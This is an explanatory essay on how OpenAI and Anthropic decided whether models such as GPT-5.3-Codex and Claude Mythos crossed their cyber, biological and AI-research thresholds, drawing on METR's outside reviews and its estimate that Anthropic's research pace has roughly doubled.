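OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds, defines High capability in cybersecurity as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI decided to treat its new coding model as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but could not rule it out.

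OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested exploit-finding with professional capture-the-flag challenges, complete attacks with a simulated network called Cyber Range, and consistency with CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications. Earlier models had failed at least one of these tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three.

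OpenAI said that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The capture-the-flag challenges have attack paths laid out in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range has no defenders to notice an attack. After these results, OpenAI no longer had its reason for ruling out High capability, so it added safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed, may have been only slightly more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. Any fixed threshold will sometimes separate two nearly identical models, but this does little harm if everyone understands that passing triggers a precaution.

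OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of its release as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which sounds like a finding about the model. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, a report by an outside security tester, instead calls the rating "a conservative deployment posture". GPT-5.3-Codex did well on Irregular's narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of its longer attack scenarios, a weaker result than Altman's words, taken literally, would suggest.

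OpenAI takes a similar approach in biology, where it treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though every model it tested scored below the median scientist on one set of questions about laboratory protocols. It also counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A refusal does not show that the model could have answered correctly, but counting it as a failure could make a capable model look safe.

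#### Known biological weapons

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed it. More than a dozen experts had rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had chosen a score of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic applied strong real-time filters to conversations and controlled who could be exempt from them.

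By September, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities. The general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, kept the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Moving from "hard to be confident" to a definite yes changed little in practice, as the decision rule implies, because raising a probability already well above the cut-off does not change what the developer should do.

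Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel weapons that could be far deadlier than past catastrophes. If at least a third of the experts had given a rating of 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that Mythos Preview might plausibly have crossed CB-2. Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed it, mainly because Mythos Preview had poor scientific judgment and Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare expert talent.

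Some precautions don't depend on a threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Anthropic's scaling policy did not require this. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work.

Developers can also set a result aside because the test is saturated. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run online influence campaigns. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the people targeted were simulated. Both are good reasons to doubt that the threshold had been crossed. But OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests also had serious limitations,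 and OpenAI treated passing them as enough to justify a precaution. Whether a result that is inconclusive about a capability justifies a safeguard depends on the safeguard's drawbacks.

### A survey in place of the saturated tests

Both companies have been more willing to rule out dangerous capabilities in AI research. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for its AI research threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

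The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. Five of the 16 respondents did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had thought less of the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly.

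The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent. An answer at this floor is censored in the same way as a test score at a ceiling. Even if every respondent answered "unlikely", a developer with a cut-off of 5 percent could not tell whether they put the chance above or below it. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

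METR had other objections to the survey. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and one table's heading was a request for capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results toward lower risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR also doubted that staff could judge these effects accurately, because its own randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers had made it sceptical of such surveys.

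In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that earlier studies had found gaps between perceived and measured gains. If so, most people's answers are probably too high. The same bias would lead respondents to overestimate a model's usefulness in a survey like Anthropic's, whereas METR's objections to the wording of that survey suggest that the wording led them to underestimate it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

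METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This is sensible evidence, but the absence of reports could not have supported Anthropic's decision to release the model, because the public use came afterward.

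Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's most important objection was that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

### Daily use as the main evidence

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly because employees had used it extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer formed this judgment by talking to employees and observing how research was going, and the automated research tasks played no part in the decision.

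A survey of 18 people gave it only moderate support. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the other 13 said zero, the average would be about 17 percent. But the threshold requires either replacing the whole research staff or dramatically speeding up progress, so this average is not the probability of crossing it. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it kept the original answers. That made the survey more trustworthy, given METR's concern about such follow-ups.

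Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic argues that this is consistent with its conclusion that progress had not doubled. Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so in its view faster researchers do not speed up progress to the same degree. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress scales as a power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed it up by only about 1.3 times. Anthropic's estimate depends on a relationship between productivity and progress that nobody had measured at such high levels of AI help.

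Anthropic had also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

External testers found a larger improvement on an unpublished machine learning task, where Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little. But the testers warned that the task had unusually fast and clear feedback, so it might be especially easy to automate.

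Because of this evidence and the upward bend in its capabilities index, Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". It still thought it unlikely that the model could dramatically speed up research without being able to replace most researchers. It reasoned that so much talent and computing power already goes into AI research that narrow skills would have to be extreme to have such an effect, and that staff would notice if they were. This reasoning directly answered the possibility METR had raised, but evidence from later in the year counts against Anthropic's reasoning.

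### METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) describes two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

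The pace of research has no maximum score, so measurements of it cannot saturate as a set of tasks can. Earlier attempts to measure it had used indirect signs. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. Even doubling each researcher's output would less than double the pace of progress, for the reason Anthropic had given in April.

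METR then studied the question inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main measure was growth in Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025, compared with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

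| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other factors probably played a larger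 part in late 2025.

In September, Anthropic had described the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that a year's progress was 1.9 times the normal amount. The jump was worth about five months at the old rate, so alone it would raise a year's progress to only about 1.4 times normal. For the total to reach 1.9, the other models would also need to have improved faster than the old rate. METR had the advantage of examining scores for unreleased models, whereas Anthropic's public fit stopped at Mythos 5.1.

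#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's central estimate is very close to the factor of two in Anthropic's policy. Fitting a simple curve to the 95 percent interval gives a probability of about 40 to 55 percent that the true ratio is at least 2, depending on the shape of the curve. A stricter reading of the policy would count only the acceleration caused by AI. If AI caused 80 percent of it, progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI alone had doubled it, and the probability would fall to about 20 to 30 percent. Both ranges are far above 5 percent, although they leave out the uncertainty about which benchmarks to use, and METR's starting period may differ from the one in the policy.

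Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic came close to agreeing that same week, when it stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The company had faced the same question in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more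 informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. With uncertainty this large, 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, but a reader told only that the figure is below the threshold would assume it is well below. In September, Anthropic concluded that the contribution of Mythos 5.1 to research was "in line with current trends". If the current trend is already close to twice the old pace, as the private estimate suggests, that conclusion is not much evidence that the model is below the threshold.

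However, crossing the threshold need not mean that a catastrophe is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed what METR calls the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written in April that it wanted the threshold to take effect early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. A false alarm usually does much less harm than a late warning, which argues for acting even at a fairly low probability that the threshold has been crossed.

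#### Mythos 5.2

Four days after METR published its study, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that neither CB-2 nor the threshold for automated research applied. In a summary for the system card, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on a test of training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

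METR had made these observations by September 23, before it finished the larger study, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view. Together, the two assessments suggest that research can go about twice as fast even if no model can do all of it, which Anthropic had considered unlikely in April. The evidence is tentative because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, but it supports METR's objection that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration.

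Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2 drew criticism for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but objected to the decision on automated research, which came days after METR had estimated that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. The objection is strong if the policy's first condition refers to total progress, as in Cotra's description, but weaker if it counts only the progress caused by AI. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by publishing the calculation it uses.

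### From scores to thresholds

Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then makes an intuitive judgment. In one biology exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to produce research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this modest improvement probably does not cross the threshold, but wants to know what number would.

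Anthropic publishes marks for some individual tests, but it has no published rule for combining the results into a final decision. For Mythos Preview, it said in advance how many critical errors in a protocol would count as notable and how many experts would have to give the top rating. The model was above some marks and below others, and a reader cannot work out which combination of results would have changed the outcome.

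The wording of a threshold can also leave room for judgment. Anthropic admitted in April that, read literally, the CB-2 definition already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they provide "significant help" by making expert teams more productive. The company said it had meant help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it planned to revise the text. The intended meaning is reasonable, but Anthropic explained it in the same document in which it judged the model below the threshold, so an outsider cannot tell whether a higher score would have led to another clarification.

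Anthropic's main reply, at least for AI research, is that formal tests favour the well-defined, easily checked work that models do best. If so, models would score high despite serious weaknesses in ordinary research, and it would be hard to show outsiders the basis for judging those weaknesses. The external testers' warning about their own task and METR's results on work that requires judgment both support this. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is also consistent with it. One of the achievements it lists is formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, an impressive result that a computer can check step by step.

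A developer could use this reply to explain away any test result. It could count a failure on a formal task as evidence of a limitation, and dismiss a pass because that kind of task is easy for models. To avoid this, the developer would have to say beforehand what it expects a model above the threshold to do in ordinary work.

Anthropic supported its view with three examples of failures by Mythos Preview. In one, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, and more turned up after the user asked for a triple check. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory answers to a question that a single test could have settled. These examples show what kinds of mistakes the model makes, but staff found them by searching through reports of problems. A company with thousands of sessions to search would probably find three bad ones even if the model had crossed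 the threshold, so the examples alone have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic's stronger claim is that these problems recur often and have persisted despite months of work by several employees, which would be much less likely for a model able to replace its researchers.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to take that claim on trust, along with much of the evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

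Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish its methods. If they really do make AI research twice as fast, publishing them could make the problem worse. Giving an outside reviewer access to the private evidence is a sensible compromise, and METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic makes its reviews more credible. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the February report, though it removed nothing. By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

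Readers still have only METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways. The August risk report shows how much withheld information can matter. Its public and private versions could both be accurate, but only readers of the private one knew how close the estimate was to the threshold.

Simplified accounts can also omit the qualifications that METR did publish. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks. There is much less evidence for messier work.

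### Keeping tests ahead of the models

Developers have tried to replace their tests, but models have caught up quickly. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range in April 2025, rebuilt its capture-the-flag set that July, and added more Cyber Range scenarios with three later models. Less than ten months after Cyber Range appeared, GPT-5.3-Codex passed the marks on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. It left a few scenarios unsolved, so the tests could still distinguish some stronger models, but they could no longer rule out High capability.

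In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, so the company shifted its focus to whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and turn them into working attacks. These results are harder to compare across models, because each search uses different software, but they are much closer to the harm the threshold covers.

Anthropic acknowledged in April that its decisions increasingly depended on subjective judgment, and that late in the evaluation it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It expected to need much higher standards if progress continued. Measuring the pace of research is one way to replace the saturated tests, but it is slow. METR's study took eleven weeks, during which Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

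An estimate of pace also measures past progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. If that is right, an estimate near two could be out of date within months. In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on various research inputs.
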